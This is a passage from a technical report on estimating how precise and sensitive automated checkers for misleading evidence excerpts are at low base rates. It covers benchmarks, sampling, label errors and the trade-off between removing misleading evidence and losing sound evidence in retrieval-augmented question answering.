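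That should raise the detection rate, but it won't remove false alarms. On the physician-labelled texts, where every error was a wrong statement on the page, the best of the eight judge designs caught 51.3% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. At a base rate of 2%, precision would be about 9%. The judge had no source to consult in that test, so an excerpt checker might do better.

Fact-by-fact checking is harder to transfer from clinical notes to excerpts. A clinical note is supposed to record all the important facts of a consultation, so a missing fact may be a fault. But an excerpt is supposed to leave out nearly all of its source, so a checker that flagged every missing fact would flag almost every excerpt, whether or not it was misleading.

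In the clinical results, this happens quickly even when the text is meant to be complete. Precision is again calculated for a base rate of 2%.

| When the checker flags a note | d | f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% | 16% |
| A critical or supporting fact is absent | 59.0% | 35.7% | 3% |
| Any of about 62 unfiltered facts is not fully covered | 99.0% | 98.7% | 2% |

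The last rule comes from the separate fact-by-fact method, which did not remove unimportant facts or grade the rest. The rule's flags are useless because the chance of an omission after a flag is still the base rate.

Some systems learn importance from what people choose to keep. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict which sentences from a patient's records clinicians include in their summaries. The system then lists the high-scoring sentences that an AI-written summary does not cover. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary from these lists, compared with 3.3 from a pipeline of language models. These counts include any omission confirmed by at least one of the two clinicians, and they don't measure how many of the listed sentences were unimportant.

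For excerpts, the checker would have to judge whether each left-out sentence changes the verdict on this particular answer. A general importance score would not be enough, because importance depends on the question.

Models may not judge consistently how much a detail matters without a written rule. In Fox and colleagues' study, two models graded the severity of the same clinical details and agreed barely more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, given a written rubric, reached 0.66. "Would this sentence change the verdict?" is a more definite test than "Is this fact critical?", but no one seems to have measured how consistently models apply it to excerpts.

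Asking the verifier about each sentence separately would also add false alarms, as trying many context windows does. Suppose a section contains 40 sentences besides the excerpt, and the verifier wrongly calls 0.1% of harmless sentences material. If its errors are independent, it will flag 3.9% of sound excerpts. If 2% of excerpts are misleading and the verifier catches 80% of those, about 29% of its flags would be correct.

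## How can precision be measured when misleading excerpts are rare?

A developer can estimate a checker's precision from a benchmark, which is a test set with known answers, or from a sample of live excerpts that people have compared with their sources. The developer must adjust benchmark results for the base rate, and the adjusted figure is reliable only if the benchmark's sound excerpts resemble real ones. About 200 labeled live excerpts give a useful estimate of precision, but estimating how many misleading excerpts the checker misses can take thousands.

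### Recomputing precision from a benchmark

Benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of errors than a system would meet in use, because a natural mix would need thousands of labelled items to include a few dozen errors. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested whether language models can judge if a web page supports the claim that cites it. Their benchmark is a long report on 25 topics with 624 citations. They altered about 60% of the claims, for example by describing the Taylor series, an infinite sum in calculus, as finite. According to the final labels, only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims, which means that many of the unaltered claims were unsupported too.

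The study counts a good citation as the positive case, so its error rates are the reverse of the ones used here. Its false negative rate is the share of good citations that a model rejects, which is the false-alarm rate f. Its false positive rate is the share of bad citations that a model accepts, which is 1 − d.

The table shows precision for three of the eight models, calculated from d and f, first at the benchmark's own base rate and then at 2%. The values of d and f follow from the study's totals, F1 scores and values of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

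| Model | F1 (sound citations) | d | f | Precision on the benchmark | Precision at π = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 97% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 86% | 18% | 95% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 98% | 45% | 91% | 4% |

More than nine in ten of each model's flags are correct on the benchmark, but fewer than one in ten would be at a base rate of 2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini have almost the same F1 score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rejects about two and a half times as many good citations, so its precision at a 2% base rate is half that of GPT-5.4-mini.

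The benchmark has 509 unsupported citations and only 115 supported ones, so it measures the detection rate d much more accurately than the false-alarm rate f. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's false-alarm rate runs from 24% to 41%. A benchmark for rare errors should have many more supported citations than unsupported ones.

Some researchers discard positive items until the benchmark has a realistic base rate, but this wastes labels. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested programs that detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. Their main test set had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 others, so at a base rate of 2% they could have kept only about 17 of the hijacked sessions. An earlier version of the study discarded sessions this way, and the confidence interval for one detector was about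 two and a half times as wide as with reweighting.

### When the sound excerpts differ from real ones

Recomputing precision this way assumes that d and f stay the same in use, but f can vary greatly with the kind of sound items in the test.

Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect. One of their detectors caught 77.1% of hijacked sessions but wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, which were harmless sessions that resembled hijacked ones. The table gives the detector's precision at a base rate of 2% for three mixes of harmless sessions.

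| Harmless sessions in the test | f | Precision at π = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives (the actual test set) | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

The detector and the base rate are the same in every row, yet precision is three times as high in the first row as in the last. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that a precision figure means little without a description of the negatives used to measure it.

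A benchmark for excerpts could lead to the same mistake. Suppose a checker catches 80% of misleading excerpts and wrongly flags 15% of hard negatives and 1% of other sound excerpts. If 5% of the benchmark's sound excerpts are hard negatives, the false-alarm rate f is 1.7%, and the developer would predict a precision of 32% at a base rate of 1%. But if hard negatives make up 40% of the sound excerpts in real use, because the sources are clinical trials full of harmless caveats, f is 6.6% and precision at the same base rate is 11%.

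The developer can avoid this error by measuring f separately for each kind of sound excerpt and weighting the results by how common each kind is in real use:

f = h × f(hard) + (1 − h) × f(ordinary)

Here h is the share of sound excerpts that are hard negatives. It is much easier to estimate than π, because hard negatives are common enough to appear many times in a sample of a few hundred excerpts. But the developer needs a rule for recognising them, such as "the next two sentences contain a limitation that leaves the answer unchanged".

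Artificial test items can also contain accidental clues. In the same study, a detector using word counts separated hijacked from harmless sessions almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.999. One of its strongest clues was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary training sessions and 5% of hijacked ones because of how a model generated the data. On a second benchmark, the detector did no better than guessing. A test set of misleading excerpts would have the same fault if its builders began every reversal with "However".

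A benchmark made up entirely of hard negatives doesn't measure performance on ordinary cases. Such benchmarks were common in early work on pairs of texts. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, studied models that decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The standard dataset paired each question with a true duplicate or with a different question on a similar topic. The best model had an F1 score of 80.2% on this roughly balanced test.

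Mussmann and colleagues then tested the models on all possible pairs of questions, of which only about 1 in 190,000 was a duplicate. At a threshold that caught a fifth of the duplicates, no model had a precision above 3.5%. Because duplicates were so rare, a false-alarm rate of about 3 in 100,000 was enough to make precision that low.

One model confidently labeled a question about overcoming seasonal affective disorder as a duplicate of one about puberty. The training data had contained few unrelated pairs, so the models had never learned to reject them. These models are now old, but a test that leaves out ordinary, sound excerpts would still miss this kind of failure.

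### A retracted claim about precision

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a tool for a problem similar to misleading excerpts. Some AI systems store short memories of earlier conversations, and these can lose qualifications. In Kwon's example, a remark that someone had heard about Alice's promotion is stored as a memory that she was promoted. The tool compares each memory with its source and flags lost qualifications.

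The tool's precision was 0.73 on one collection of memories and 0.34 on another, which a model had written from business emails. Kwon first took the lower figure as a measurement of the tool, but later retracted that claim and attributed the figure mostly to the emails. Of the 29 bad memories Kwon found in the email sample, 27 contained invented or wrongly inferred claims, and only two had lost a qualification, which is the fault the tool was meant to detect.

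The retraction is right that 0.34 doesn't describe the tool alone, but the change in base rate explains only part of the drop. Kwon's counts allow a rough comparison:

| Collection | Share of memories that were bad | d | f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection (44 memories) | 45% | 95% | 29% | 0.73 |
| Business emails (94 memories, weighted) | 29% | 33% | 27% | 0.34 |

Precision would have fallen to about 0.58 if only the share of bad memories had changed. Most of the remaining drop came from the detection rate, which was lower because the labels counted every memory that could mislead a reader, including kinds the tool was never designed to catch. The false-alarm rate hardly changed. The samples are small, and Kwon had used the first collection to choose the tool's settings, which may have inflated its results there.

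A developer of an excerpt checker could have the same problem if annotators marked every unsupported answer as a misleading excerpt. The checker would seem to miss most of these answers, although many would not involve omitted text. Kwon gives no detection rate for lost qualifications in the emails because it would rest on two cases.

### Labelling the flags

Measuring precision on live excerpts avoids the problem of an unrealistic benchmark. Precision concerns only the excerpts that the checker flags, so a developer can measure it by having people compare a random sample of flagged excerpts with their sources.

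In the earlier batch of 10,000 excerpts, the checker raised 575 flags, of which 80 were correct. If annotators read 200 of the 575, they should find about 28 misleading excerpts, an estimated precision of 14%. The 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, or about 4 after correcting for the sample being more than a third of all the flags.

The sample of flags has to be random, because flags that users have complained about, or those with the highest scores, would give a different precision from flags in general.

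The same 200 labels also give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, f. If 172 of the 200 labeled flags are wrong, then about 495 of all 575 flags are wrong. When the base rate is low, almost all of the 10,000 excerpts are sound, so f is close to 495 divided by 9,900, or 5%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. The estimate would barely change even if the checker had missed a hundred misleading excerpts.

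### Labelling the excerpts that passed

The detection rate is much harder to measure, because the missed excerpts are hidden among thousands of sound ones. In the example, 9,425 excerpts pass the check and 20 of them are misleading. If annotators read 300 of these at random, they have about an even chance of finding no misleading excerpts.

Finding no misleading excerpts in a sample of unflagged ones would be weak evidence that the checker misses few. At 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the 9,425 unflagged excerpts could still be misleading, which is 94 excerpts. If the checker had caught 80 misleading excerpts and missed 94, its detection rate would be 46%. The 80 is also an estimate, based on the sample of flags. If the true number of correct flags were 53, near the bottom of its range, the detection rate could be as low as 36%.

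Reading more excerpts improves the estimate slowly. If annotators read ten times as many of the passed excerpts, 3,000 in all, they would find about six misleading ones, which would put the detection rate roughly between 66% and 92%. That range is still too wide for the developer to tell a good checker from a mediocre one.

A developer who mainly wants to know whether to trust the flags can start by checking the flagged excerpts. But if readers will treat a pass as a sign that an excerpt is safe, it also matters that the checker misses few misleading excerpts.

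### The rule of three

The 1% in the last example comes from a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

In the running example, nine in ten flags can be correct only if the false-alarm rate, f, is below about 0.1%. Under the rule, a developer would need to test about 3,000 sound excerpts without a single false alarm to support a claim that f is that low. With one false alarm, the developer would need about 4,700.

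A good checker could easily fail this test. With a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of checking 3,000 sound excerpts without a false alarm.

Most published tests are much smaller. Fox and colleagues' main test of omissions in clinical notes had 112 clean notes. Even if their methods had flagged none of them, the false-alarm rate could still have been 2.7%. At a base rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80%, precision would then be only 38%.

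Abbasi and colleagues show how to report a perfect score. Their word-count detector raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, so its calculated precision at a base rate of 2% was 100%. They also published the upper limit on its false-alarm rate, 0.4%, and the resulting lower limit on precision, 77.1%.

The rule assumes that the checker's results on different excerpts are independent, but results on excerpts from the same document often aren't. If a checker misreads the layout of one clinical trial report, it may wrongly flag several excerpts from it. Three thousand excerpts from 100 documents therefore provide less evidence than 3,000 excerpts from 3,000 documents. One remedy is to calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole documents instead of single excerpts.

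### Sampling some excerpts more often than others

A simple random sample of live excerpts contains few flagged excerpts and even fewer misleading ones. Stratified sampling divides the excerpts into groups and takes a chosen number from each. Each labelled excerpt is then weighted by the size of its group divided by the number of excerpts sampled from that group, which corrects for the unequal chances of selection.

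In Kwon's email study, the tool flagged 406 of 1,415 memories and passed the other 1,009. Kwon drew 150 memories from each group, or 37% of the flagged ones and 15% of the others. Kwon then mixed the two samples and labelled each memory without seeing the tool's verdict, finishing 101 of the 300 by the time of the analysis. Because Kwon sampled a smaller share of the passed memories, each bad one found among them counted for about two and a half times as much as a bad one among the flagged memories.

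In the running example, the weights differ much more. Each of the 200 labelled flags stands for about 2.9 flags, while each of the 300 labelled passes stands for about 31 excerpts. If annotators find no misses, the estimated detection rate is 100%. One miss lowers it to 72%, and two lower it to 56%. The estimate is correct on average, but one or two labels can change it substantially.

Importance sampling extends the idea by giving every excerpt its own chance of selection, q, which is higher where a label is likely to be informative. To estimate the detection rate, annotators label the selected excerpts, and the developer then uses only the ones that prove to be misleading:

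d ≈ (sum of 1/q over the misleading excerpts that the checker flagged) / (sum of 1/q over all the misleading excerpts found)

Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, used the method to test image classifiers on categories that made up no more than 0.1% of a collection. The best choice of q depends on how likely each image is to be a positive, which no one knows in advance. Their program therefore worked in rounds:

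1. It selected a small batch of images for people to label.
2. It used the labels to learn how the classifier's scores related to the true chance of a positive.
3. It chose the next batch with the improved estimates.

Poms and colleagues could estimate a classifier's F1 score with a standard error of about 7 percentage points using as few as 100 labels. A random sample of 50,000 images still left a standard error of about 5.5 points. They could also reuse images selected for one classifier to test two similar ones, although the squared error was up to twice as large. Such reuse would help a developer compare several verifiers.

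The method needs a score for each excerpt, but a context-expansion check shows only whether the verdict changed. One possible score is how much the verifier's estimated probability that the text supports the claim falls when context is added. An excerpt whose probability fell from 95% to 60% would be more likely to be sampled than one that stayed at 95%.

This works badly when the verifier is confident but wrong. If it overlooks the sentence about year two, the probability won't fall and the excerpt is very unlikely to be selected. If an excerpt with a 1 in 500 chance of selection does enter the sample, it counts as 500 misses and lowers the estimated detection rate in the example from 80% to about 14% or less. Poms and colleagues limited this problem by ignoring images with low scores, which made the estimates more stable but could undercount misses. For an excerpt checker, some of the labels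 should always come from the excerpts the verifier was most sure about.

### A pool with no misleading excerpts

If a developer knows that a collection contains no misleading excerpts, they can count every flag in it as a false alarm. They can then run the checker on thousands of excerpts without any new labels.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used this approach in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran detectors of AI writing on 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy, without knowing which applicants had used AI. But three of the six admissions cycles closed before ChatGPT could have had much effect (OpenAI released it one day before the last of those three deadlines), so the researchers assumed that people had written all the essays from those cycles.

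The detector GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of these earlier applicants when Isley and colleagues counted only its high-confidence verdicts. Another detector, Pangram, did so for 0.3%. The researchers chose these settings because looser ones produced more false alarms. These rates are per applicant, and each applicant submitted several essays, so the rates per essay are lower.

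In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants, so a false-alarm rate of 0.8% hardly affected the total. In the running example, the same rate would make half of all flags wrong.

A pool without positives gives no information about the detection rate. Isley and colleagues say they could not meaningfully estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, and rely on other studies for that estimate.

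No cutoff date like ChatGPT's release can identify a pool of sound excerpts, because people have always quoted selectively. A developer could create an artificial pool by surrounding sound excerpts with unrelated text that can't affect the answer. This would show how often extra length or random noise changes the verdict, but it would leave out harmless caveats, so the measured false-alarm rate would probably be too low.

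A more realistic pool would be live excerpts that people have already checked in full. At a base rate of 1%, annotators would have to read about 3,030 excerpts to find 3,000 sound ones. The developer could then test each new version of the checker on this pool. But if the developer also adjusted prompts to avoid false alarms on the pool, the results would gradually become too favourable.

### Errors in the labels

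All these methods assume that the labels are correct. But when misleading excerpts are rare, even careful annotators can be wrong about half of the excerpts they label misleading.

Annotators face the same base-rate problem as the checker. Suppose they read all 10,000 excerpts in the example and recognise all 100 misleading ones, but also wrongly mark 1% of the 9,900 sound ones as misleading. That adds 99 errors, so about half of the 199 excerpts they label misleading are sound.

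The effect on the results depends on whether the annotators and the checker make the same mistakes:

| Label errors | Measured precision | Measured d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 80% |
| Unrelated to the checker's errors | 15% | 43% |
| All on excerpts that the checker wrongly flagged | 31% | 90% |

If the annotators' and the checker's errors are unrelated, the checker flags only about five of the 99 mislabelled excerpts. The other 94 wrongly count as misses, so its measured detection rate falls by nearly half. If the same harmless caveats mislead both the annotators and the checker, the checker's false alarms count as correct flags, and its precision and detection rate both look better than they should. This risk is greater when language models help produce the labels. In Leung and colleagues' benchmark, six models proposed the labels before a human reviewed them, and two of those six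 were also among the eight models tested.

A 1% error rate would be good for this kind of work. When Kwon labelled 40 of the memories a second time, only 28 of the new labels matched the old ones. Some of the mismatches involved an "ambiguous" category, but among the 35 memories that received a clear verdict both times, eight changed, six of them from good to bad. A single annotator's standard can evidently shift between readings.

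A second annotator can remove many false positives with little extra work, since only the excerpts already marked as misleading need another reading. If the second annotator also wrongly marked 1% of sound excerpts and the two annotators' errors were independent, only about one of the 99 mistakes would remain. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because annotators will often misjudge the same difficult sentences. The second reading should also include some excerpts that the first annotator considered sound. Otherwise, the second annotator may expect every excerpt to be misleading.

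Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, by missing real cases. Mussmann and colleagues assumed that any pair of questions not marked as a duplicate was different, then checked some of the apparent false alarms by hand. For one of the weaker models, most were real mistakes, and the estimated precision rose only from 8.2% to 9.5%. For their best model, about two-thirds of the apparent false alarms among similar questions were actually duplicates, and the estimate rose from 55.1% to 79.3%. Missing labels lower the measured precision of a good checker more, because more of its apparent false alarms are correct.

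Developers should recheck all the apparent false alarms and a sample of the apparently correct flags before calculating precision. If they recheck only the apparent false alarms, corrections can only raise the precision.

### What a useful report contains

Abbasi and colleagues end with a checklist for detectors of hijacked agents, and several of its items apply equally well to excerpt checkers. A reader needs enough information to recalculate precision for a different collection:

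- **Task and unit:** what counts as misleading, which changes of verdict cause a flag, and whether the figures refer to excerpts, claims or answers.
- **Checker:** the model version, the test date, the prompt, the amount of surrounding text and any threshold. The developer should fix all of these before seeing the test results.
- **Counts:** the number of correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct passes, with confidence intervals for d, f and precision. F1 or accuracy alone is not enough.
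- **Base rate:** the value of π in the test, the value expected in use and the evidence for it. If that evidence is weak, the report should give precision at several base rates, such as 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%.
- **Sound excerpts:** where they came from, the share that were hard negatives and a separate false-alarm rate for each kind.
- **Sampling:** how many flagged and unflagged excerpts people read, how the developer selected them and what weights the calculation used.
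- **Labels:** who read the excerpts, whether they could see the checker's verdict, how often they agreed and what happened to ambiguous cases.

Annotators who labelled 200 flags and 300 passes from the example checker could report that about 14% of the flags were correct, plus or minus 5 percentage points, and that the false-alarm rate f was about 5%. If they found no misses among the passes, they would also have to report that the detection rate might be below 50%.

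## What does it cost to discard good evidence?

When a checker wrongly discards a sound excerpt, the system must answer the sub-question it supported from weaker evidence, from the model's memory, or not at all. For questions with five steps, the checker from the running example (π = 1%, d = 80%, f = 5%) cuts the share that use a misleading excerpt from 4.9% to 1.0%, but about 22% of questions lose at least one sound excerpt. Automatic discarding does more good than harm only if using a misleading excerpt does more than 6.2 times as much harm as losing a sound one. In published tests, filters for retrieved passages mostly improved answers when much of the retrieved text was useless, but some made answers much worse when most of it was good.

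### What happens after a wrong discard

Suppose the system is answering "Does the drug lower mortality?" from the trial report with the harmless remark about patients over 70. The checker mistakes the remark for a reversal and flags the excerpt. Some systems delete rejected text immediately. *Towards Adaptive Memory-Based Optimization for Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose filter drops every passage it judges irrelevant to the current query. After such a deletion, a system can continue in three ways.

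A system that discards a good passage can use a lower-ranked one instead. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, measured how much a lower-ranked passage can reduce accuracy. On 2WikiMQA, a set of questions that need several facts, Llama-2-13B had an F1 score of 56.0 when given Google's top result for each step. With a result from around ninth place, it scored 33.0, barely better than the 32.0 it reached with no passages. A real system should lose less, because it could use the second result, which would usually be better than the ninth.

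A system that discards good evidence can also answer from the model's memory. In *Hi-Q* (2026), GPT-4o-mini without documents gave the exact answer to 29.4% of the multi-step questions in HotpotQA and 13.1% of those in MuSiQue. How much accuracy is lost depends on the model and the subject. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had medical experts check individual statements in AI-written answers. When Llama-3.1-8B cited a relevant retrieved passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.0% when it cited a source from memory. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 96.4%. The statements in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so the gaps are only a rough guide to the effect of losing a passage.

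A checker can also fail to give an answer. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) studied a fact-checking system built on a 9-billion-parameter model. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle. In 33 of these cases, the model had all the evidence it needed. It gave no verdict in 15 of them, and in the other 18 it reached a verdict that the system's validation rules overturned. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 65.0%.

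Those rules check the form of a verdict, such as whether the model marked at least one passage as supporting it. In one case, the model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

Missing evidence at one step can cause errors at later ones. Pavlíček and colleagues give the example of checking a claim that the founder of a company called Acme was born in France. The system has to find out who the founder is, where that person was born and which country that place is in. Without the excerpt that names the founder, it can't search for the birthplace. If it guesses the wrong name from memory, it may find sound excerpts about the wrong person. A context-expansion check would pass all of them, and the final answer would look well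 supported.

### A question with five steps

Suppose each of the five steps depends on one excerpt, and errors are independent. If 1% of excerpts are misleading, the chance that at least one of the five is misleading is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. A checker that misses 20% of misleading excerpts leaves one in use at 0.2% of steps (1% × 20%). The chance that at least one misleading excerpt remains then falls to 1 − 0.998⁵, or 1.0%.

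The checker also removes a sound excerpt at 4.95% of steps (99% × 5%), so over five steps a question has a 22.4% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.9505⁵). The table gives the results for 1,000 questions.

| Questions out of 1,000 | No check | Flagged excerpts discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Use at least one misleading excerpt | 49 | 10 |
| Lose at least one sound excerpt | 0 | 224 |
| Have a sound excerpt at all five steps | 951 | 736 |

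The check removes misleading excerpts from 39 questions but doesn't replace them with better ones, so none of the 39 gains the evidence it needs. The check can therefore only reduce the number of questions with complete, sound evidence.

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the number of questions that lose a sound excerpt from 224 to about 49. But many rates measured on related tasks are above 5%. Verma measured 13.1% for GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning on legal citations, and at that rate half of all five-step questions would lose at least one sound excerpt.

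If false alarms clustered in a few difficult documents, fewer questions would lose evidence. But search often misses some of the required passages before any check runs, and a false alarm then removes evidence from an already incomplete set. *DocHop-QA* (2025) reports that one retriever's top five results contained all the required passages for only 39% of questions, although retrievers found individual passages much more often.

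### A second source for each step

If the system has two excerpts per step, from different sources, a step loses all its evidence only when the checker removes both. With independent errors, the chance of wrongly removing two sound excerpts at a given step is 0.0495², or about 0.25%. Over five steps, 1.2% of questions lose both excerpts for at least one step, compared with 22% when each step has only one excerpt.

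The extra excerpts also add chances to be misled. With ten excerpts, 2.0% of questions still have a misleading excerpt after the check, up from 1.0% with five. Nearly all of these questions also keep the sound excerpt from the other source, and only about 0.1% of questions have a step that relies on misleading evidence alone. But the second excerpt helps only if the model detects the disagreement. When *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) gave models contradictory evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 detected every inconsistency, while many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest.

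The protection against losing evidence depends heavily on false alarms being independent. The table shows what happens if a false alarm on one excerpt makes a false alarm on the other more likely.

| Chance that the checker also wrongly flags the second excerpt | Questions with a step that loses two sound excerpts |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 1.2% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 100% | 22% |

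A verifier is likely to make the same error on both excerpts, because it compares them with the same claim. Two reports of the same trial will probably mention the same limitation about patients over 70, and a verifier that misreads it in one report may well misread it in the other. The sources can also share faults. If two news articles rely on one press release, both may leave out the result from year two.

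Using a different model for the second excerpt may not help much. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same evidence to ten models from eight families, and two problems recurred across the models. Models declined to decide, and validation rules overturned verdicts. The researchers did not check whether the evidence was sufficient in that experiment, so some of the refusals may have been justified.

### When discarding pays

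Let M be the cost of using a misleading excerpt and S the cost of losing a sound one, each compared with having no excerpt at that step. Among N excerpts, the checker removes πdN misleading ones and saves M each time. It also removes (1 − π)fN sound ones and loses S each time. Discarding pays only if:

πd × M > (1 − π)f × S

This means M/S must be greater than (1 − π)f / (πd), the number of false alarms for each correct flag. In the running example there are 495 false alarms and 80 correct flags, so M must be more than 6.2 times S. The table shows the minimum ratio at other base rates, for a detection rate of 80%.

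| Base rate (π) | f = 10% | f = 5% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 125 | 62 | 12 |
| 1% | 12 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Whether a filter is a good choice depends on the setting. *RARE* (2026) describes two automatic filters that removed faulty items while building a test set. Human reviewers agreed with only 57.5% and 50.8% of the rejections, so there was nearly one mistaken rejection for each correct one. This was acceptable because losing a good test item does little harm, while keeping a faulty one makes the test less valid. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), a question-answering system, instead sets its filter to keep a document in doubtful cases.

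M and S depend on what the system does without the excerpt. Suppose a sound excerpt always produces a correct answer and a misleading one always produces a wrong answer. A correct answer scores +1, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −w. If the system declines to answer without the excerpt, M is w and S is 1. Discarding is then worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 6.2 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That could easily be true of a question about drug doses, but probably not of one about film history.

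The result is different if the system always guesses from memory. Let a be the share of these guesses that are correct. Removing a misleading excerpt turns a wrong answer into a correct one with probability a, so M is a(1 + w). Removing a sound excerpt turns a correct answer into a wrong one with probability 1 − a, so S is (1 − a)(1 + w). The factor 1 + w cancels, and the condition becomes:

a / (1 − a) > 6.2

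Every mistake does the same harm, whether it comes from a misleading excerpt or a bad guess, so the severity of a wrong answer no longer matters. Discarding evidence helps only if the model answers correctly from memory more than 86% of the time. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini does so only 29.4% of the time.

Whether models decline to answer therefore matters, and the evidence is mixed. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), most models correctly replied "Unanswerable" when the researchers removed every document. But *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when they had some documents but not enough. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice clinical questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice. Even the better models chose it in fewer than 40% of cases. A five-step question with one missing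 excerpt is closer to the last two tests, because the model still has four excerpts that make an answer seem possible.

One reason to discard suspect evidence is that telling a model to decline works well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading, according to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026). *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on a passage with a false answer planted in it. When the models answered, they repeated the false answer 59.6% of the time and were correct only 4.3% of the time. A genuine excerpt without its context differs from a planted falsehood, but both give the model a plausible reason to answer wrongly. Removing such text might lead the model to decline instead of giving a wrong answer.

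### What tests of evidence filters found

Published experiments mostly test filters for irrelevant passages, not misleading excerpts, but they still show how answers change when a system removes good evidence along with bad.

Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023) reported an early success in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They trained a model called FILCO to select useful sentences from retrieved passages and pass only those to the answering model. Scores rose on all six tasks, which included question answering, fact-checking and dialogue. With five passages per question, the score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, was 47.6% with the full text, 52.9% with a filter that kept or dropped whole passages, and 61.8% with FILCO. On HotpotQA, the scores were 61.5, 62.3 and 65.0, in the same order.

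FILCO had a lot of useless text to remove. On Natural Questions, the top passage contained the answer only about half the time. At a base rate of 50%, discarding text helps overall even if losing good text does much more harm than using bad text. Most of the tasks also rewarded a short answer or a single verdict, so an answer could get full marks even if FILCO selected a sentence without its qualification. The same trimming might create misleading excerpts in a system that quotes its evidence.

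*InfoGain-RAG* (2025) also reports that filtering raised accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, by 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points for six Qwen and Llama models.

Yoran and colleagues used a small entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, to test each intermediate answer against the retrieved passages. If any answer failed, the system ignored all the passages and answered from memory. They found that this led to both gains and losses. The table gives the scores for Llama-2-13B with good and bad passages.

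| Questions | No passages | Top Google result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 22.1 | 27.7 |

When the passages were random, the filter restored every score to what the model achieved from memory. When the passage was the top Google result, the filter removed about two-thirds of the benefit of searching on 2WikiMQA and more than half on Bamboogle. Both sets contain questions with several explicit steps, and the filter discarded the whole chain of evidence if it rejected a single answer. The losses were much smaller on Natural Questions, where each question has one step.

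Yoran and colleagues examined 25 cases from each dataset in which the filter's entailment score was low but the passages led to a correct answer. In about half, the entailment model was wrong, because the passage did support the text. In at least a third of the rest, the answer or the steps were correct but did not follow directly from the passage, probably because the answering model combined it with information from its training. A strict verifier would also reject those passages, although they were useful.

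Kim, Sohn and colleagues report both lost evidence and answer accuracy. Experts labelled 3,200 retrieved passages and judged about 22% of them relevant. Used as a filter without special training, GPT-4o kept 32.4% of the relevant passages. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the experts' labels kept 65.7%, so it still lost about a third. It also removed about 87% of the irrelevant passages, and because these were so common, about 90% of its removals were correct. If only 2% of the passages had been irrelevant, the same error rates would have made only about 5% of its removals correct.

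The trained filter helped a weak model more than a strong one:

- **Llama-3.1-8B:** with 16 passages per question, filtering raised accuracy on three of five medical tests, by up to 6.0 percentage points. The other two scores hardly changed.
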